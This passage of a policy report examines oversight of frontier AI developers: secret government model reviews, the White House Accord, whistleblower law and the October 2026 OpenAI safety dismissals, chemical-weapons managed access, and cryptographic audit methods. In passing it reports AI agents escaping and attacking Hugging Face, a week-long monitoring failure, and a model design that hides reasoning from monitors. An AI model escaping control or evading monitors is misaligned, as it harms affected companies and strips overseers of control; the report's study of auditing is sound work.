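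Whether to publish the coverage threshold is harder to judge. A published threshold could help a developer stay just below it, but a developer that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether it should ask for a review.

### Public criteria and secret tests

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should be classified. She objects to unlimited discretion and proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

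| Question | What the order provides | What De Mooy proposes |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA's director sets a threshold of cyber capability | Published categories of capability, a standard of evidence and a decision procedure |
| How long can the review last? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal authority |
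| Who gets early access? | The developer and the government choose together | Published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No reporting duty | Annual statistics and prompt notice of any restriction |

Release by default is the most debatable of these proposals, because reviewers might discover a serious danger on the thirtieth day. De Mooy would let them extend a restriction if they named a legal basis and gave their reasons. Export controls may not provide that basis in every case, so Congress might first have to create it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

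Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission for a release. He expected officials to keep saying no as long as there was no standard. He also argued that developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, and that they need experience with real users to improve its safeguards.

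Ball has a tie to OpenAI, and his essay opens with a statement that it does not give the company's views. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) dates the essay to 26 June. OpenAI stood to gain from fewer restrictions that day because GPT-5.6 was going into limited preview. But Ball also called the government's security concerns legitimate, and De Mooy reached a similar conclusion about the missing criteria. If the framework contains the requirements, Ball's claim that literally nobody knew them is now out of date, since companies have read the framework, but everyone else still doesn't know them.

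Export controls can combine public criteria with secret methods. De Mooy notes that for decades the rules have included published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip. Exporters can compare their products with these limits, while the government keeps its assessment methods classified. But officials used the same area of law to restrict Anthropic's models without publishing any criteria or a way to get the restriction lifted.

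The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing power used in training, as in California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer knows this number before training begins. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms achieve more with less computing power, and further training that uses little computing power can add abilities to a finished model. De Mooy would therefore use it only to decide which models to look at, alongside tests of what they can do.

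For example, the government could announce that it reviews any model able to break into widely used software without human help, but keep secret which programs it uses in the test and how it scores the attempts. Developers would know roughly whether a model would be reviewed, but they could not prepare it for the exact test.

### Who can oversee the reviewers

Congressional committees have the broadest powers. They can subpoena documents and witnesses, read classified material in closed sessions and restrict an agency's funds. The law also requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, though it is unclear whether testing an American company's model counts as one.

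Usually only a committee's majority can issue a subpoena, so in 2026 the Democrats mostly wrote letters. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that in September the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the framework. Some Republicans are also concerned. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter to Clayton from one senator of each party.

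Democrats take control of the committees in January 2027. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts their numbers at 250 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto. A subpoena does not need the president's signature, so the new majorities can demand the framework much more easily than they can replace it with a law. The administration could still claim executive privilege, and the framework might no longer be in effect by the time the resulting court case ended.

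A committee that obtained the classified test results would face the same secrecy rules that kept Senators Wyden and Udall from speaking openly about phone records. Oversight is also divided among the committees responsible for the Treasury, the NSA, Homeland Security and Commerce, so each could see its own department's part of a decision without seeing the whole, as happened with the FAA staff who dealt with Boeing.

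Inspectors general, who investigate from inside the departments, can read classified records, subpoena documents from companies and report serious problems to Congress. An inspector general could compare how the NSA treated Anthropic and OpenAI, which neither company can do itself. But the heads of the departments that run the review can stop an investigation on national security grounds, provided Congress is notified. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

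An inspector general works best when there is a rule to check conduct against. If the framework leaves a decision to the NSA director's judgement, an investigator can say little about whether it was right. No inspector general covers the White House, so moving a decision there from the Commerce Department removes it from an inspector general's oversight.

A journalist could request the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the Treasury refused. The judge could then read the document in private and compel the release of any part that no exemption covers. The government would have a much stronger case for withholding it if the framework were classified. The Blaze reports that it is, although the order does not require classification.

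A developer would find it harder to get help from a court. The order gives it no enforceable rights, and a company that has agreed to an official's request has no decision to challenge. The export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. If the evidence is classified, the judge may hear only the government's explanation of it, as the surveillance court did, and *Reynolds* may stop the judge from reading it at all. A developer may also be reluctant to sue an agency that will review its next model.

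Annual statistics are the weakest check but the easiest to introduce. De Mooy asks for the number of models reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. The intelligence agencies already publish yearly figures on some kinds of surveillance. If the review statistics showed that half of the reviews had run past 30 days, Congress would know to ask about the delays. The statistics could not show whether the tests were any good. Readers could often work out which model a figure referred to, but this would do little harm because customers already notice late releases.

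### The White House Accord

In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on how the companies should control their own models. On 3 December they set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

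On this schedule, a company may hire its auditor a month before auditing standards exist. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing internal controls. The milestones don't specify what the auditor may see, whether it may publish its findings, what happens if a company fails, or whether the auditor's report goes to the officials who review the company's models. The company hires the auditor, and the committee belongs to its own board, so a company could meet every deadline without showing any incident to an outsider it had not chosen.

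### The review against the five conditions

There is a specific reason to withhold the review's test methods and detailed results, so secrecy about them meets the first condition. Secrecy about the rest of the framework does not, because the official's remark about unclassified material gives no reason for withholding it.

It partly meets the second. The public knows that the review and the framework exist, but the government does not announce which models it has examined, so outsiders learn of a decision only if the company mentions it or customers lose access. If officials quietly asked a developer to change a model and the developer agreed, nobody else might ever learn of the request.

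On the third condition, government testers, unlike a hired auditor, are independent of the developers, although they depend on what a company volunteers. They are less independent of the models, which the government also wants to use. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA therefore helps decide who else may use models that it wants for itself. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) warned in May that a review run by intelligence agencies and shaped by industry would not be independent. No independent body is known to have examined the review as a whole.

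The fourth condition is not met, because the 30-day limit applies to the government's early access, not to the secrecy. The order sets no date for publishing or reconsidering anything.

Developers face consequences, as Anthropic's nineteen days showed, but the reviewers face hardly any. If the NSA approved a dangerous model, or held back a safe one to favour a competitor, the order would not require anyone to find out. This lack of oversight also adds to the fear that a small group could gain exclusive use of the most capable systems, because officials choose the trusted partners in private.

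Publishing the framework would let developers and Congress see which decisions officials have to justify, though it would not meet all five conditions. It would probably do little harm to security, because officials have already shown the document to staff at several companies, and a foreign intelligence service would need to reach only one of them to get a copy.

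## Employees who report what the company withholds

Congress is unlikely to subpoena a document it has never heard of. Auditors and regulators, too, can ask only about what they know or suspect exists. An employee may know that the company skipped a test, that someone deleted a log, or that a summary sent to the state omitted the worst result. At Theranos, employees' complaints helped give inspectors a reason to look. Employees can also misjudge what they see, since few of them know the whole company, but an inspector can use a report to decide what to check without first accepting it as true.

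### What an employee may keep or copy

Suppose a safety researcher in California discovers that her company's monitoring system failed for a week while AI agents were working, and that the company illegally left this out of a report to the state. She takes the least risk by copying nothing and relying on her memory. If she tells an official the title and date of the internal report on the failure, the official can demand the original. If she took a copy, it would survive if someone deleted the original, but the company could accuse her of stealing a trade secret.

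Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), copying a trade secret without authorisation can carry up to 10 years in prison, but only if the person intends someone other than the owner to profit and intends or knows that the copying will harm the owner. A researcher who only wants to report a danger should not meet that test, but her employer could still sue her.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added section 1833(b), which gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. They cannot recover exemplary damages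 or legal fees from an employee they didn't notify.

Under the U.S. Code, the immunity does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as accessing files without authorisation. The Code does not specify whether an employee may take home documents that she was allowed to read at work. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee said he had taken an insurer's documents so that his lawyer could report wrongdoing. A federal court in Massachusetts let the insurer's claim proceed because he had not yet shown what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. The immunity does not prevent a company from dismissing an employee who reports, and its text does not mention claims for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

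### Whom an employee may tell

California's SB 53, as published on FindLaw, forbids a frontier developer to dismiss or otherwise retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct it. The developer also may not use a confidentiality agreement or other contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

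Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI, a legal research organisation, finds the limits of this group unclear in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, but notes that all employees under California contracts are protected when they report violations of SB 53. Contractors are not protected, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

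Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee every month and inform its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any the employee accuses. Anonymity may offer little protection if only four people knew that the monitor had failed. But the directors would still receive the warning and could not later claim they were unaware of it.

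The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who learn through work of breaches of certain EU laws and report them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to breaches of that Act. The directive covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. They may report inside the company, or go straight to a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had a legitimate reason.

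The directive also protects some people who go public. Usually, they must first have reported to an authority and waited three months, or up to six in some cases, without appropriate action being taken. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little. But the directive works through national laws in Europe, so it probably offers little to a researcher employed by an American company in California.

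The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), proposed in the U.S. Congress, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, then go to federal court if the Secretary had not ruled within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and twice the lost pay, and no contract could waive them.

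The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the federal AI whistleblower bill was still pending. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next Congress.

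| Who receives the report | Trade secret immunity | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal channel | Not covered | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Government | Covered, if in confidence and about a suspected violation | Attorney General or a federal authority | National authorities and EU bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress |
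| Private auditor | Not covered, unless perhaps the auditor passes the report to an official | Not protected | Not protected, unless the company has the auditor run its internal channel | Not protected |
| Press or public | Not covered | Not protected | Protected in an emergency or after other routes fail | Not protected |

An employee who tells a private auditor what she knows has little or no legal protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. One argument against such a law is that officials commit a crime if they reveal a company's secrets without authority, whereas an auditor's duty of confidentiality usually rests on a contract.

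The federal immunity covers secrets that reach an official "directly or indirectly", so it might cover an employee who asked an auditor to pass a report to the Attorney General. It would not cover an engineer who disclosed too much when answering an auditor's question.

The auditor's staff may also lack protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that an evaluator employed by a testing organisation is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer. The federal bill would probably not protect her if she reported that the developer had misrepresented her results. They propose covering anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. The trade secret immunity already applies to any individual, so she could at least report a suspected violation to an official without facing a trade secret claim.

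### Danger that breaks no law

Suppose instead that the company had no legal duty to report the monitoring failure and had never promised to monitor its agents. The trade secret immunity would no longer apply, because it requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53 would still protect a covered employee, but only if she reasonably believed that the failure created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

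An OpenAI employee who warned officials in June 2026 that agents might break into another company would have struggled to meet that standard. As far as anyone knows, the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The employee could have argued that a later escape might be far worse, but a court would have had to agree.

The EU's rules leave a smaller gap, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a serious danger may therefore be a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording.

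The federal bill would protect reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. But Gitau and colleagues object to the bill's wording on an appropriate response, which the law for government employees does not contain. OpenAI, for example, could have argued that cleaning up after the earlier escape was an appropriate response, and that an employee who still reported a danger had no protection.

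A broad standard could also let an employee who had lost an ordinary technical argument present the disagreement as a danger that managers had ignored. The words "substantial and specific" should exclude most such cases. Officials would receive these reports in confidence, so a mistaken one would take up the company's time but should not expose its secrets.

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests also protecting employees who report that a company has broken its own safety protocols. A court could judge whether a company broke a protocol more easily than whether a danger existed, although companies might respond by writing vaguer protocols. SB 53 already does part of this, since it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But the federal bill covers only violations of federal law and dangers that meet its standard,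 so it would protect an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 only if the breach also involved such a danger.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Legal protection helps only if employees trust it enough to risk what they have earned. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They note that courts have not settled whether an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover equity she had not yet fully earned.

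In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to say that it existed. In Pozen's terms, it was a deep secret, because the public had no reason to suspect that a contract was keeping former employees silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later argued against developing AGI in secret, refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked nearly $2 million by doing so.

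Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise had been mutual. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat of losing it could have kept people quiet. Similarly, the current federal bill would make agreements that discourage reporting unenforceable against protected reports, but an employee who didn't know this might still obey one. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to forbid such agreements, as a Securities and Exchange Commission rule already does for reports to that agency.

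In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let employees report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to punish employees who made risk-related information public after other routes had failed, but accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. SB 53 has since provided an internal channel and protected some reports to government, but it did not provide a channel to an independent organisation.

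### The dismissals of October 2026

Two years later, a dispute centred on contact with outside organisations. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by the *Hindustan Times*, describes the investigation that led to the dismissals. On 1 September *The Information* had reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. Balesni says that investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt had helped METR study the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked the three to unlock their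 personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information.

OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had violated the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Indian Express (2026) quotes a 9 October statement in which OpenAI described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had discussed in public.

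Korbak, the main technical contact for METR's investigation, says the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He says it didn't specify what he had done or when, and gave him nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed any company secrets.

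Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong. In an open letter, all three denied being the source of the leak and said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

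OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers shared, with whom, or which rule it believes they broke. Nolan cites a *Bloomberg* report that some of the information concerned architecture. Both sides could be partly right, since Korbak may have had authority to talk to METR but told it something he should not have. The company may also have punished a real violation more harshly because the researchers were critics, which would be hard to prove even from its internal records.

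Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning colleagues that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. If he is right, SB 53 might help him, even though it does not protect contact with METR. He would need to show that he was a covered employee, that his warnings described a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and that they contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies.

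The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from outside evaluation. The company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors six weeks later, but those agreements limit which employees the assessors can talk to.

### Leaks and silence

OpenAI has good reason to investigate leaks, because design ideas are easy to pass on. The Free Press Journal reports that a man was arrested weeks before the dismissals for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. A leak can also harm safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disputed *The Information*'s account of Astra but worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

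A design that hides a model's reasoning is a trade secret, but it may also be dangerous. An auditor who knows nothing about it cannot judge whether the company's monitoring will still work, and the employees who could explain the design now have more reason to keep quiet.

An unexplained dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking to auditors, even if it was justified. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may decide it is safest to say nothing. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be too afraid "to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have an interest in this argument, and there is no independent measure of the effect. Auditors would also find it hard to detect, because a frightened employee may give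 the same answer as one who has nothing to report.

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish an employee's file, but not a fair reason to refuse the employee written reasons for a decision about them. A company may fear that those reasons would become evidence in a lawsuit, but withholding them on that ground does not protect its models.

### Written rules and an outside hearing

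Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic already has a simple one. According to Hindustan Times, its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Staff can follow a short list of exceptions more easily than a policy that requires approval for each conversation.

An exception for architectures would not have settled the dispute at OpenAI, because the researchers were concerned about architecture. A better rule would let an employee tell an auditor that a new design weakens monitoring, and by how much, without explaining how the design works. If the auditor needed the technical details to check the claim, the company could give them to one named person under tighter security.

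The rules should also name an approved channel that keeps a record. Disappearing messages, which Korbak defended as a basic security practice, limit what a thief can steal from a phone, but they also destroy evidence that could show an employee had not leaked the company's secrets.

Written rules would do little if the company alone decided what they meant after an embarrassing leak. An outside body, perhaps a retired judge and a technical expert whom neither side employs, could hear disputes. The company could cut off a suspected employee's access immediately, but it would keep paying her and give her written reasons within 10 days. The body would read the policy and the messages in confidence and hear both sides. It would decide whether she had broken a rule that was in force at the time, and publish its decision without revealing the secret. If the company had agreed in advance to accept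 its rulings, the body could also order reinstatement or compensation.

In Korbak's case, the body would ask whether he had told METR anything he wasn't authorized to share. If so, his former colleagues would learn which rule to follow. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to give another reason or take him back.

Companies could object that American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and that the body would be one more group that knows their secrets. The companies would also probably pay for the body, which could make its members reluctant to rule against them. Several developers could fund it jointly, or a state could appoint the members and charge the companies a fee.

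A private body would also depend on companies agreeing to take part. Legislators could give employees firmer protection by adding approved auditors to the list of people they may report to. They could also subject those auditors to the same penalties for leaks as officials, which would answer the concern that private organisations have weaker duties of confidentiality. The protection should cover only information about a danger or a violation, so an employee who gave an auditor an unrelated trade secret would still be breaking the rules.

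## Inspection that does not expose the secret

A developer takes less risk if an auditor can get an answer without seeing the secret information behind it. Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem with chemical plants, which contain valuable commercial processes and sometimes military secrets. They agreed on managed access, which lets the host hide sensitive items but obliges it to try to answer the inspectors' question another way. Cryptographers have developed comparable methods for data.

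### Managed access to chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the plants that member countries must declare. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, even at an undeclared site. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the procedure from the treaty's Verification Annex.

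The requesting country must name the site, the rule it thinks the host has broken and its grounds for suspicion. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and the inspectors monitor the exits once they get there. The two sides can argue for up to 72 hours about where the site's boundary lies, but the host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

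The host first tells the inspectors which equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors then draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors may see. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter instead of all of them.

Suppose the inspectors want to know whether a covered reactor has been making nerve agent. The host could lift part of the cover or let them look in from the doorway. It could also let them take a sample and test it only for the chemicals listed in the treaty. That test would detect nerve agent without revealing the recipe for whatever medicine the plant makes.

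The treaty requires the host to make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the inspectors' concern, which does not guarantee them an answer. But the host may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation, and the inspectors' report must assess how much access they received and whether it was enough. The host can ask for confidential passages to be left out of the report, but the OPCW's staff decide. Most of the AI evaluators' agreements let the developer decide what to leave out.

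OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers secrets that inspectors do see. Inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated things they notice. Sensitive plans can stay locked up at the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The Director-General can discipline anyone who breaks the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the organisation is not liable for leaks, so a company whose valuable process was leaked might get no compensation from the organisation.

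The same approach could work for the dispute over OpenAI's model Astra, whose design reportedly made less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI could keep the design secret and still let an auditor test whether it weakened monitoring, by planting misbehaviour in a few hundred tasks and counting how often the monitor caught it.

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection, the full procedure, since 1997. Inspectors still train for one, and in May 2025, 13 of them practised complex scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical agents. A real inspection might start badly, because 51 of the 193 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use. In March 2026, France and other members used a milder procedure, a formal request for clarification, according to OPCW's *Circulation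 of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

Governments may not have needed challenge inspections because the threat of one deters cheating, or they may have avoided them because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing. Either way, nobody knows whether inspectors would get a useful answer from a host with something to hide. The routine inspections are better evidence that companies can admit inspectors and still protect their secrets, but those companies have declared their plants and expect the visit.

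### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no comparable system for checking compliance. Negotiators began work on a protocol to add one in 1995, and in March 2001 their chairman, Tibor Toth, proposed a compromise text. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The Arms Control Association reported that he also refused to endorse further negotiations.

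Some of the reasons that *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives for rejecting the protocol concern secrecy. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient, so inspectors might learn a trade secret just by walking through. The United States also had the most extensive biodefence programme that any country at the talks had described, and it considered full declarations too dangerous to national security.

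The draft included protections for such secrets, but Mahley thought companies would have to use them so heavily that doing so would attract suspicion. A rival could then make a false accusation that the company could disprove only by giving up its secrets. This objection applies to any form of managed access. It is weaker where hiding things is routine, because an inspector can't infer anything about a particular plant from a cover that every plant uses.

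Mahley argued more broadly that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information. Chemical weapons require recognisable plants that a country can list, but a country could divert almost any sizeable biology laboratory to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Ward (2004) added in *The BWC Protocol* that a single room of ordinary equipment could produce enough agent for a devastating attack, and that a country could grow it within days of deciding to use it.

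Mahley also objected that the US Senate would not ratify the draft, and that some countries wanted to use the protocol to dismantle export controls on sensitive biological equipment. Ward blamed several governments. Russia wanted fixed definitions and permitted quantities of germs, which he thought would have protected illegal work from challenge. Iran, China, India and Pakistan led the campaign against export controls, while many developing countries wanted the protocol to guarantee them aid. Western countries disagreed about how closely to copy the chemical treaty, and so did officials within the US government.

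Ward concluded that the talks would have failed even without the American refusal. He had been deputy head of the US delegation until that February, so he had an interest in spreading the blame. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, noted that statements made on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries at the talks had just supported the chairman's text as the basis for a final agreement. The Acronym Institute relayed a suspicion that some delegations had endorsed it to "score cheap points" because they expected Washington to refuse. China, Iran and Pakistan had asked in May to return to the older draft, so their later support does not prove that they would have signed, and the American refusal meant that they never had to decide.

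Secrecy was therefore one of several obstacles, and better covers for equipment would not have helped inspectors find a hidden laboratory. Frontier AI is like chemistry during training, because training a leading model takes a large data centre, which inspectors could locate and list. Once the model exists, AI is more like biology, because a stolen copy can run on much less hardware.

### Sealing a log

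A developer can rewrite its incident log without anything leaving the building, so inspectors could not detect the change by watching the gates, as they can watch for lorries at a chemical plant. To make such changes detectable, the developer could publish a hash of its log every evening, much as Anthropic has hashed its vulnerability reports. An auditor who later received the log could check it against the hashes. Cryptographers call this a commitment because the developer can no longer change its account without being caught.

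If the developer hashes the log as a whole, the auditor needs all of it to check any part. A Merkle tree removes that requirement. Suppose the log has 1,024 entries. The developer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which takes ten rounds because 2^10 = 1,024. The developer publishes only this last hash, called the root.

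To check entry 1, the auditor needs the entry and ten other hashes. The first is the hash of entry 2, the second covers entries 3 and 4, the third covers entries 5 to 8, and so on up to the tenth, which covers entries 513 to 1,024. The auditor hashes entry 1, combines the result with the hash of entry 2, hashes the combination, and repeats this with each remaining hash in order. If the final result matches the published root, entry 1 has not changed since the developer published the root.

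The ten hashes cover all the other entries, since

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023,

but they do not reveal what any of those entries contains. With a common type of hash, they take up 320 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text. A log of about a million entries would need only 20 hashes for each check.

The developer has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could uncover a short, predictable entry, such as "no incidents today", by hashing likely guesses until one matched. The developer also has to publish the root somewhere it doesn't control, or it could show one root to an auditor and another to a regulator. And it has to publish often, because a company that publishes a root only every three months could alter entries for up to three months without being detected.

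A published root would also make random sampling of incidents more reliable. The auditor would choose entries at random after the developer had published the root, when the developer could no longer soften an embarrassing entry undetected. In the California case, if OpenAI had published weekly roots, the Attorney General could have checked that nobody had edited the incident log after the subpoena arrived. The state would still have needed a court to make the company hand over the entries.

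### Running a test on hidden weights

Secure hardware can hide a model's weights from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the developer. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, the auditor sends in the encrypted questions, and the processor runs a program that both have approved and releases only the score. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program, using a key the manufacturer built in, so the auditor can check that the developer did not substitute another program.

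The two sides must trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Researchers have broken the protections of several commercial designs, and a developer that keeps the machine in its own building has plenty of time to tamper with it. The approved program can also leak secrets, since a test that returned the model's full internal activity would reveal far more than one that returned "passed 412 of 500". But an auditor who wants to know why the model failed the other 88 questions may need more information than the secure hardware was set up to release.

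### Proving a claim without the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it or relying on a trusted chip. Roughly, the prover turns a calculation into a long list of equations and commits to the secret numbers in them. The verifier checks the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied this to audits of language models. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a text or how much its performance differs between two groups, and what result would be acceptable. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer cannot train the model to do well on them. The developer runs the model and sends the result with a proof. The auditor learns whether the committed model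 achieved that result, but nothing else about the weights.

Generating a proof took an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second for a text of 512 tokens (a few hundred words). These figures come from benchmarks of the main operations in a model, so a complete proof could take longer. The method uses a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, and this copy may behave slightly differently from the model the company uses.

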